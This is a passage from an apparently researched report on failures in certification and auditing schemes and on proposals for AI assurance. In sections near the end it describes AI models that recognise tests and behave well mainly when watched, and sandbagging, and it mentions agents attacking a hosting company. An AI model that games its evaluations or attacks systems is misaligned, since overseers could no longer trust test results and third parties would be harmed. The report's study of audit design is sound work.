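If both figures are accurate, TRUSTe carried out most of its reviews and paid less than $200 for each one it missed. A large member's yearly fee could be many times that, so a certifier that considered only these sums would have found it cheaper to skip the reviews. The settlement did make future lapses more expensive. The FTC (2015) approved a final order in March 2015, and each violation of it could bring a penalty of up to $16,000.

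The agency could prove that TRUSTe's own records didn't match its published promise, but the case doesn't show that any particular seal was undeserved. A site that missed its yearly review may have been behaving well, and the high share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members came at least partly from who applied. Because a definite promise can be checked against records, it is useful to buyers, but it also gives a cautious certifier a reason to promise less. A firm whose website said only that it reviewed members "regularly" would have been much harder to pursue.

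### The breast implants and the missing gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with an unauthorised silicone gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system in its role as a notified body (an organisation that a government designates to check products under EU law). TÜV suspended PIP's certificates in March 2010, once the fraud came to light. Because PIP became insolvent, many of the women who had received the implants sued TÜV.

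Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. German judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) established that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. However, if evidence suggests that a device may break the rules, the body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's role is to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can claim damages.

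This rule leaves a gap, because the evidence that should have alerted TÜV was in records it had no general duty to read. A certifier that looks at less will therefore have fewer warnings to act on.

The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court upheld the liability of the certifier TÜV. The court reasoned that a certifier must be more vigilant with products suspected of endangering patients, and that TÜV should have checked where the raw materials came from. For several years, the implant maker PIP had bought obviously too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. If TÜV had noticed this, surprise inspections would have been called for, and they would have found the unauthorised gel.

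The same kind of check would work on software. If the X-ray company says it ran every new version on 100,000 test images, its bills for computing time should reflect that. An auditor who compares two sets of records, at least one of them made by an outsider, is much harder to fool than one who reads only what the company prepared for the visit.

TÜV has a serious defence. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that PIP systematically hid the gel from TÜV's auditors, and that TÜV's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. French criminal courts found that TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud. But a certifier that was deceived may also have been careless, and the civil cases are about whether TÜV was.

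The courts have disagreed about that for years. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes how a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, while German courts had until then rejected such claims. The Aix court cleared TÜV in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Aix court found against TÜV in 2021. In May 2023, thirteen years after the discovery of the fraud, the highest court quashed rulings from three appeal courts, in part or in full, and sent the dispute to Lyon.

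The sums are large enough to matter to any certifier. The 2021 ruling accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each, about €40 million in total. Lawyers for thirteen other women reported awards averaging €16,555 (*Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, The Star, 2023). If each of the 13,456 women received that average, the total would be about €223 million. In 2018 a lawyer for TÜV told the Jersey Evening Post that TÜV had paid €5.7 million by then.

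### Breaches at certified Korean companies

South Korea's state-backed ISMS-P certificate covers how a company manages information security and personal data. By December 2025, 263 companies held one and 27 of them had suffered data breaches, according to Asia Economy's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*. None had lost its certificate. These figures alone don't prove critics' claim that the scheme is a formality, because they include no breach rate for similar companies without a certificate, and holders may be larger and more attractive to attackers.

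Coupang, a large South Korean online retailer, earned its first certificate in March 2021 and renewed it in March 2024. In November 2025 it reported a breach that turned out to affect about 37.5 million people. The ZDNet Korea article *3755만명 개인정보 털린 쿠팡, 보안인증 박탈되나…9일 청문* (박, 2026) reports that Coupang has had four data leaks since it was first certified. In February 2026 investigators found that it fell short of the certification criteria in how it separated staff duties and managed encryption keys.

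This is better evidence against the certificate than the breach is, but it doesn't show when the shortfalls began. If they already existed in March 2024, the renewal audit missed them or let them pass. If they came later, the yearly follow-up was at fault.

A Korean certificate can also save a company money after a breach, because the regulator may count it as a mitigating factor and cut the fine by up to half at one stage of the calculation. SK Telecom, a mobile operator, could not claim the reduction because its certificate covered only some customer services. Coupang's certificate covered all its services. The rule therefore gives companies a good reason to certify more of their services, but it also encourages them to hold a certificate as insurance against fines, which is less sensible.

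South Korea fined Coupang about 625 billion won in June 2026, including 424 billion for the data breach. South China Morning Post's *South Korea hits Coupang with record US$409 million fine for data breach* (2026) reports that the privacy commission blamed inadequate basic safeguards. In November a Seoul court rejected Coupang's challenge to the breach portion of the fine, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026).

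Withdrawal has been slower. The law allowed it for serious violations, but the government did not define "serious" until late December 2025. According to Asia Economy's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*, a company should now normally lose its certificate if a violation harms more than 10 million people, if it breaks the law repeatedly, or if it acts deliberately or with gross negligence and causes serious social harm. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which certified Coupang, has called the company to a hearing on 9 December 2026. If KISA revokes the certificate, it will be the first revocation since the scheme began in 2018.

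A threshold of 10 million victims is easy to apply, but it measures harm, not the quality of the company's security, so a company with weak security keeps its certificate if nobody attacks it. KISA also has to decide whether to withdraw certificates it issued itself, and withdrawing one may mean admitting that its own audit was poor. When certification was voluntary, the regulator also had no clear way to make a company go through certification again once its certificate was withdrawn, as an official at the privacy commission acknowledged in 2025.

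The government announced a broader reform in April 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it shifts assessments away from checking documents and towards live demonstrations and penetration tests, in which the assessors try to break in. Certification will become compulsory for large holders of personal data and some other organisations, with full implementation planned for 2027. Certified companies that suffer a breach already face follow-up reviews with twice the usual staff and time, according to Asia Economy.

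Under the reform, the government will also assess how reliable each certifier's work has been, and take the result into account when it allocates future reviews and decides whether to renew the certifier's status. In the earlier calculation, this raises the future business that a lenient certifier stands to lose, even if no one sues. Whether it works will depend on how the government measures reliability. If it counts breaches among a certifier's clients, certifiers will avoid companies that attackers often target.

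### The allegations against Delve

Automation has made it less clear who does the checking. Delve, an American firm, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits, including SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls. In 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of the firm's clients, accused it of supplying fake compliance in a piece titled *Delve*. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the main claims, which are that audit conclusions were generated before the observation period ended and that controls were marked as effective although evidence was missing.

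Delve denied this. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

An outsider could settle the accusation about timing, because a conclusion written before the end of the period it covers could not rest on all the evidence. If Delve's reply is correct, the question becomes one about the auditors who signed. A buyer who holds such a report should find out which firm signed it and who supervises that firm, because they can learn little about either from the name of the software.

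### Whether liability would make auditors more careful

In the earlier example, an auditor gained €20,000 by passing a weak client and risked €500,000 of future business, with a 2 per cent chance of exposure. If exposure also brought damages of *L*, leniency would pay only when

*f* > *d* × (*V* + *L*)

Damages of €500,000 would be just enough to remove the temptation, because 2 per cent of €1 million is €20,000. That seems modest beside the implant awards.

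Larger damages would also raise costs for honest auditors. Suppose a court wrongly blames a careful auditor after one audit in 200. With damages of €500,000, this adds €2,500 to the average cost of an audit, or an eighth of the fee. With damages of €5 million, it adds €25,000, and the price of an audit more than doubles. Small specialist firms would probably be the first to leave the market, since they have fewer audits over which to spread the damages.

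The damages needed also depend heavily on how often failures come to light. If the chance of exposure were 0.5 per cent instead of 2, damages would have to be €3.5 million, and the same rate of mistaken judgments would add €17,500 to the cost of each audit. The back-checks described earlier cost about €4,000 an audit and require no damages, because the threat to the auditor's future business is enough. Liability is therefore the cheaper deterrent only where harm is easy to trace. AI failures will often be hard to trace, so back-checks will often be cheaper for AI audits.

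Delay weakens the threat further. At 5 per cent interest, €500,000 payable in thirteen years costs a firm only about €265,000 today, and the partner who signed the certificate may have retired by then. Insurance also weakens the threat unless the insurer examines how firms work and charges careless ones more.

The argument for liability is stronger when the aim is compensation. PIP had no money left, so the women had nobody solvent to sue except TÜV. But if certifiers had to pay whatever their clients couldn't, they would be insuring products they had only sampled, for fees that were never meant to cover that risk. A narrower rule would hold a certifier liable when it skipped a check it had promised or ignored evidence in front of it. The first part would have exposed TRUSTe to liability. Under the second, the implant case would still depend on whether purchase records count as evidence in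 front of TÜV when nobody there had compared them with production.

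## The AI assurance market today: buyers, providers and the quality of audits

Making a certifier pay for skipping a check it promised works only if the promise was clear. Firms that sell AI assurance promise very different things. DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review by a forum of British regulators, reports that the providers interviewed had no agreed definition of assurance. Some gave light advice, while others examined a system from its design to its everyday use.

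The main services are easiest to compare by what each would do for the company with the medicines chatbot.

| Service | What the assurer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Governance review | Reads the company's policies and asks who is responsible for which risks | Whether the chatbot's answers are safe |
| Bias audit | Compares the results for different groups of patients | Errors that harm every group equally |
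| Technical test | Scores the answers to a prepared set of questions | Questions nobody prepared |
| Red-teaming | Tries to provoke dangerous answers, as a hostile or careless user might | How often such answers occur in ordinary use |
| Certificate | States that the company or system meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Anything the standard leaves out |

Larger providers were more likely to offer a full technical audit, according to the DRCF. Smaller and less experienced ones often reviewed only governance.

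Many providers also sell help with fixing the faults they find. This can be good for users, because whoever found a fault usually understands it, but the provider may have to judge its own repair at the next audit.

Buyers of AI assurance include companies that build AI, companies that only use it, and public bodies. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, published by Resaro, which sells AI testing, describes work on a chatbot for official statistics, a legal research tool and a maritime surveillance system. Many providers told the DRCF that their customers bought assurance mainly for the sake of their reputation, though foreign laws were becoming a more important reason. According to Imperial College London, British defence and security bodies use outside assurers because they lack skilled staff and money, want independent tests, and may get a better price.

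### How large the market is

The best estimate of the market's size comes from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which puts the number of companies in the UK's AI assurance market at more than 524. Together they employed about 12,500 people, an average of about 24 per company, and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

The government defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are, which includes developers testing their own products. Independent providers make up only a fairly small part of the market, so the £1 billion is much more than customers spend on outside audits. The roadmap also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. The other companies may be foreign ones with British operations, but the government does not explain the difference.

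The forecasts are less useful for judging demand because they nearly tripled in ten months. In November 2024 the UK government thought the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, and a minister's foreword to the roadmap later raised the possible figure to more than £18.8 billion. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow by about 18.5 per cent a year to reach the first figure and about 30 per cent to reach the second. Both forecasts assume that the country removes obstacles to growth.

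The government also calls the quality of the market's goods and services "currently unclear". Some people and firms hold certificates of competence in AI assurance, but in September 2025 none came from a body accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A careless assurer could use such a tool in good faith and give a client the wrong advice.

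### Why demand for outside checks stays low

In 2026, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, studied the demand for independent assurance. Its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that demand falls short of the value assurance offers, and that demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations.

Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* summarises the Partnership's explanations: regulators have not made clear what they expect, many companies know little about the risks of new systems or what an independent assurer could do for them, and companies worry about exposing proprietary technology. Wahl's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026) adds from the same study that AI developers often have their own testing teams. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells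 insurance against AI failures and would benefit from a larger assurance market.

A well-informed company may still decline to buy an audit because it or its customers can't tell a good one from a bad one, so an advertising campaign might not be enough to raise demand. The Partnership partly accepts this, since it expects demand to rise as the quality of assurers improves. As with Cyber Essentials, a few demanding buyers may matter more than general awareness.

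People in the field seem to agree that persuasion won't be enough. At a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026, 46 per cent of 76 respondents picked legislation as a promising way to raise demand, and 41 per cent picked more transparency through public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on AI assurance, so they were probably more inclined than most to want laws that promote it.

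Insurers could in theory create demand for assurance by charging less to companies whose AI has passed an independent check, but they first need to measure how much a check reduces the risk. According to Wahl, most policies still don't mention AI. The Partnership concludes that insurance needs many of the same foundations as assurance, so it can't be relied on to start the market.

### What assurers are not allowed to see

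The Partnership reports that assurers often struggle to get access to the systems, components and documents they need. Developers are particularly nervous about sharing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because someone who stole a copy could run the model.

Many companies also buy their AI from somebody else. If the chatbot runs on a large developer's model, the chatbot company can't give an assurer the training records because it has never had them. The assurer can still send the chatbot questions and judge the answers, but it can't check whether the developer trained the model on those questions. If the developer did, a good score would be nearly worthless.

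Providers told the DRCF about several ways around the problem. Some place their own staff in the client's team or arrange remote access. Others ask the client to write access for assurers into its contract with the developer. This works best before the client has signed, and a small client may lack the bargaining power to insist on it.

Access also matters after release, but Pratt reports that customers request monitoring of deployed systems less than any other service. In the earlier example, monitoring would have given the company another chance to notice the chatbot's weakness in long conversations, which its tests had missed.

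### New York's experiment with compulsory bias audits

New York City created demand for AI audits through Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Employers choose and pay private firms to do the audits, and the results are supposed to be public, so the law provides better evidence of the quality of private AI audits than any other scheme. It can't show how many companies would volunteer, because the audits are mandatory.

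The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The audit covers sex and race, separately and in combination, but not age or disability.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the required calculation with an example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is

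0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule or set any other minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. But the published ratio would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue the employer under federal anti-discrimination laws.

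Under the law, an auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit. The auditor can still charge a fee for the audit, so the payment problem described earlier remains.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software to choose whom to interview. One gives its score 60 per cent of the weight, while the other gives the score 40 per cent and a manager's opinion 60 per cent. Only the first employer needs an audit, and rejected candidates have no way to find out how much weight the score was given.

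### How many audits employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits, spending up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

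The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed some behaviour that a count of audits would miss.

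The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Another employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8.

Wright and colleagues therefore suspect that employers tend to publish the favourable audits. An employer that hides a bad audit could in theory be fined up to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost it much more. The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it, because nobody outside the companies has seen the missing reports.

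Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection, with 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so employers don't hide every bad result. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding, because the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and a few low ratios can be spread over many audits. The new collection was still small for a city of New York's size, and included audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. For the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 successors from 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

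### What the published audits can show

Missing data makes many of the ratios hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27 per cent, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.53. If it had advanced all 50 instead, the women's rate would be 60 per cent, higher than the men's.

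Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this is unlikely because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 per cent. Even that is too much uncertainty to declare a tool free of bias.

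Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16 per cent of the reports used test data. At least one auditor generated the tool's scores at random. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so they produce ratios close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

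Other auditors drew broad conclusions from weak evidence. One declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool in any respect. Its clients may have kept their failures private, but job applicants see only the passes and cannot tell whether this happened.

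### The auditors' own account

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, most of whom provided audits or related services. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried out the audits, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Several combined these roles.

Providers disagreed about what independence required. Some saw no harm in advising a client they also audited. Others thought an auditor should give no advice at all, and two of these refused to call themselves auditors because they sold advice, which they also found more lucrative than helping with audits alone. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit because they considered it independent enough.

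Getting the data was one of the hardest parts of an audit. The law puts duties on employers, but most employers rent their hiring tools from a software vendor, which may hold the records and has no obligation to share them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the audit firm had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers prevented other auditors from getting data.

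*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". Another described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because roughly half of the American population is. An impact ratio based on such a guess is meaningless, because calculating one requires knowing which applicants were women and what happened to them.

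The interviews took place in the law's first six months, so practice may have improved since, and some auditors declined to take part. Several interviewees also saw benefits. One said the audits had given each client a single document about its AI system and had prompted clients to think about how to use AI responsibly.

### How the city checked the audits

The city's consumer and worker protection department relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published findings on the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

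The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent were misrouted and never reached the department.

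The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better training and asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. If it carries them out, employers will have more reason to take audits seriously. For the first two years, the city was unlikely to penalize an employer for a poor audit.

Not all of this applies to voluntary assurance. Under Local Law 144, an employer that expects a bad result has to order the audit anyway, hide it or argue that the law doesn't apply. In a voluntary scheme, it can decline to be audited, so the published results could look even better without the tools being any fairer. Auditors would still face reluctant vendors and missing data, and could still choose convenient records. But unlike New York's law, a voluntary certifier can refuse to certify a tool until the vendor hands over the data.

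### How the EU AI Act changes demand

The EU AI Act will affect far more companies than New York's law. It requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's rules, before the system goes on sale. But the makers of many high-risk systems can do this assessment themselves, so the Act will create only part of the "hard demand" for assurance that Wahl expects.

Makers normally assess their own systems for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The main exception on the list is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their makers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant official European standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, the kind of outside organisation that certified PIP's quality system in the breast implant case.

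Under the EU AI Act, AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws follows the procedures of those laws. European law treats software that informs a diagnosis as a medical device and requires outside assessment for most of it, so the X-ray software would normally need to be assessed by a notified body. A tool that ranks job applicants would not, although New York requires an independent audit for similar software. The Act will therefore create firm demand for outside assessment of medical AI and much less for hiring tools.

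Makers that assess themselves may still pay for help. In 2024, providers told the DRCF that they were prioritizing the EU AI Act, and some of New York's auditors were already preparing clients for it. Most of this work is likely to be advice and testing, which the client can keep private. It may improve the product, but it doesn't give buyers a certificate or an independent report.

The Act's deadlines have been less settled than its procedures. As passed in 2024, the Act applied its main high-risk rules to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards were behind schedule. Under this proposal, a company selling hiring software would not have to complete even a self-assessment until the end of 2027. Wahl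 describes a wait-and-see attitude among companies today, much like the one that probably held back Malta's scheme.

### Why AI is harder to certify than a device or a factory

Resaro compares buying AI with buying a car. A car buyer can look up the stopping distance that an independent tester has measured and expect the brakes to perform about as well on an ordinary road. A buyer of AI usually gets a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, which may be a poor guide to how the system will perform at work. Resaro sells a method for addressing this problem, but the difficulties it describes are real.

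One is that the product keeps changing. Suppose an auditor tests the chatbot in January and the company updates it at the start of each of the next 11 months. If every update has a 3 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one does so by December is

1 − 0.97¹¹ ≈ 0.28

Retesting every version would reduce the danger but multiply the cost. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, that company may change the model without telling the auditor. A car can also wear out between inspections, but its manufacturer doesn't usually keep changing its parts after it is sold.

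AI systems also have many uses, and each may need its own test. The same model could explain a prescription, translate a leaflet and summarise a doctor's notes. Resaro points out that fairness has to be measured differently in a chatbot, a camera system and a hiring tool. The acceptable error rate also differs, since a mistake in a medical transcript matters more than one in the minutes of a meeting.

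Rare failures make testing expensive even for a single use. To be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations, a tester needs about 300 randomly chosen conversations with no dangerous answers. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. The lower rate matters when a chatbot is widely used, because one that fails once in 10,000 conversations and has a million of them a year will give dangerous advice about 100 times a year.

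This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but often they don't. Resaro gives the example of a medical transcription tool tested on clean studio recordings. In a hospital, the tool has to handle accents, background noise and interruptions. Developers can also tune a system to a well-known benchmark, so that its score improves more than its performance in real use. Tests designed for one customer's circumstances are more realistic, but they take longer, their results are hard to compare with those of other tests, and they cost more, so a small clinic may be unable to afford them.

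Tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, are even less mature. An agent that books appointments could change the wrong patient's record and still give a sensible final answer, so a tester has to examine every step. Pratt reports that ISO was still planning its guidance for agents in March 2026, while companies were already adopting agents quickly.

Finally, an AI system may behave differently when someone tests it. The owner of the deliberately vulnerable online shop had to write two lines of settings to show the seal providers' scanners a harmless page. An AI model could mislead its testers without anyone planning it. Some models can recognise many test questions from their wording or from an artificial situation, and training that rewards good behaviour in tests could teach a model to behave well mainly when a conversation looks like a test.

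Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.2 per cent of conversations that look like tests and in 4 per cent of the rest. An auditor with a limit of 1 per cent would pass it. Asking ten times as many questions of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2 per cent rate. The auditor would have to make the test look like ordinary use, or compare the results with a sample of real conversations. The second method requires access to the system after release, when customers are least likely to ask for a check.

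## Proposals for stricter AI assurance, tested against the certification record

An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot behaves better in tests than in ordinary use needs records that only its developer has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors such records under agreed rules. The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best available. The company that sells the medicines chatbot would not qualify, but the developer of the model it runs on might.

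The paper sets out a plan for such audits but does not study how well they work. Some of its many contributors belong to organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work if developers adopted the plan.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence it deserves, using one of four AI Assurance Levels that they define. The level reflects only how closely the auditor looked, so a developer could in principle receive a high-level report that finds its safeguards very poor.

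| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
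| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered level 1 already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced developers.

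The higher levels would correct several failures in older schemes. The owner of the deliberately vulnerable online shop could show the scanners a harmless page because nobody checked that the scanners received the same page as customers. A level 2 auditor has to confirm that the model under test is the one the developer has deployed, and also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could.

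A company seeking an ISO certificate can leave its riskiest product out of the scope. At level 3, everything the developer does, including models it uses only internally, is in scope unless someone justifies leaving it out.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. TRUSTe left its seals up even when it missed its yearly reviews. Under the proposed rule, the auditor would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and a material change would downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. But the field has not agreed on what counts as material. Counting every monthly update would keep the certificate under review for much of the year, while counting only large changes could let a small update introduce a serious fault without triggering a new check.

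The levels don't specify the criteria an auditor should use to judge a developer. No detailed, widely accepted criteria exist for frontier AI, so the auditor relies heavily on the developer's own policies, which are often vague or set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk. A level 4 audit could therefore establish almost beyond doubt that a developer follows its policies, even if those policies are weak. Buyers may also misread the levels, as they could with Malta's tiered framework, and treat a three-week test as approval of the whole company.

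### Independence and incentives

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the companies they audit. Audit firms would keep consulting strictly separate from auditing, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. Other professions often regard a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each one below 15 per cent of its fees, and eleven to keep each one below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit may be necessary because so few companies build frontier models, although an auditor could also take clients elsewhere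 in the AI industry.

The proposal does not require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor until level 3. Companies could therefore still pay for their own audits at levels 1 and 2, the levels it recommends for now, and this arrangement produced many false reports in Gujarat. The proposal acknowledges the danger and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but does not recommend a particular one.

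An auditor may also need things other than fees from a developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The case shows that an auditor could refuse all fees and still be unable to work without the developer's help, though it doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

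Brundage and colleagues look to customers, investors, insurers and government purchasing to persuade developers to accept audits. They propose that public buyers specify the level of assurance, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation, especially in health and defence. This would be a clear improvement on Dubai's rule, under which a company could satisfy the buyer with a seal that gave little information about its software. But purchasing rules can't influence a developer that has no interest in selling to government, and some developers have hardly any outside customers.

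Their most important safeguard against lenient auditors is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They suggest, for example, having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. A body with these powers would need legislation, and until then they expect to rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

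### Britain's choice to certify people

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. If a hospital wanted to hire someone to test a chatbot, certifying people would show that the tester had the right skills. Certifying processes would show that a particular method, such as a bias audit, followed a standard. Accrediting firms would show that the testing company was competent and impartial. The roadmap left certifying AI products themselves out of scope.

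The government chose to start by certifying people. It thought certifying processes might imply agreement on best practice where there was none, and make it harder for firms to change their methods as they learnt more. It also worried about cost and delay. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. Accrediting firms would be difficult because AI assurers offer such varied services that few general requirements would suit them all.

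The choice is reasonable for a young market, but it deals with only one cause of bad audits. The factory inspections described earlier suggest that practical training helps more than another degree. However, a well-trained auditor can still call a major problem minor to keep a client.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who have experience of AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurer needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each, and about who should issue certificates. *Going pro?* concludes that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, because someone who can assess a bank's lending model may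 know little about social media.

The study also defines independence more strictly than ISO does. Under ISO's definition, an outside certifier can be a third party even if the client pays it. In the study's glossary, an assurer that has a contract with the client is a second party, and only an assurer without one is a third party. By that definition, most of the certificates in the older schemes came from second parties, so a buyer should ask what "independent" means when an AI audit is described that way.

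A profession could do more to deter leniency by punishing members for it. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of members, complaints and whistleblower procedures, peer review, published disciplinary decisions and, where appropriate, removal from the register. It also suggests that members' contracts should let the overseeing body see client information. Without that access, the body might be unable to find out whether a complaint was justified. Removal would be a much weaker deterrent if clients did not insist on registered auditors, because those removed could keep selling audits.

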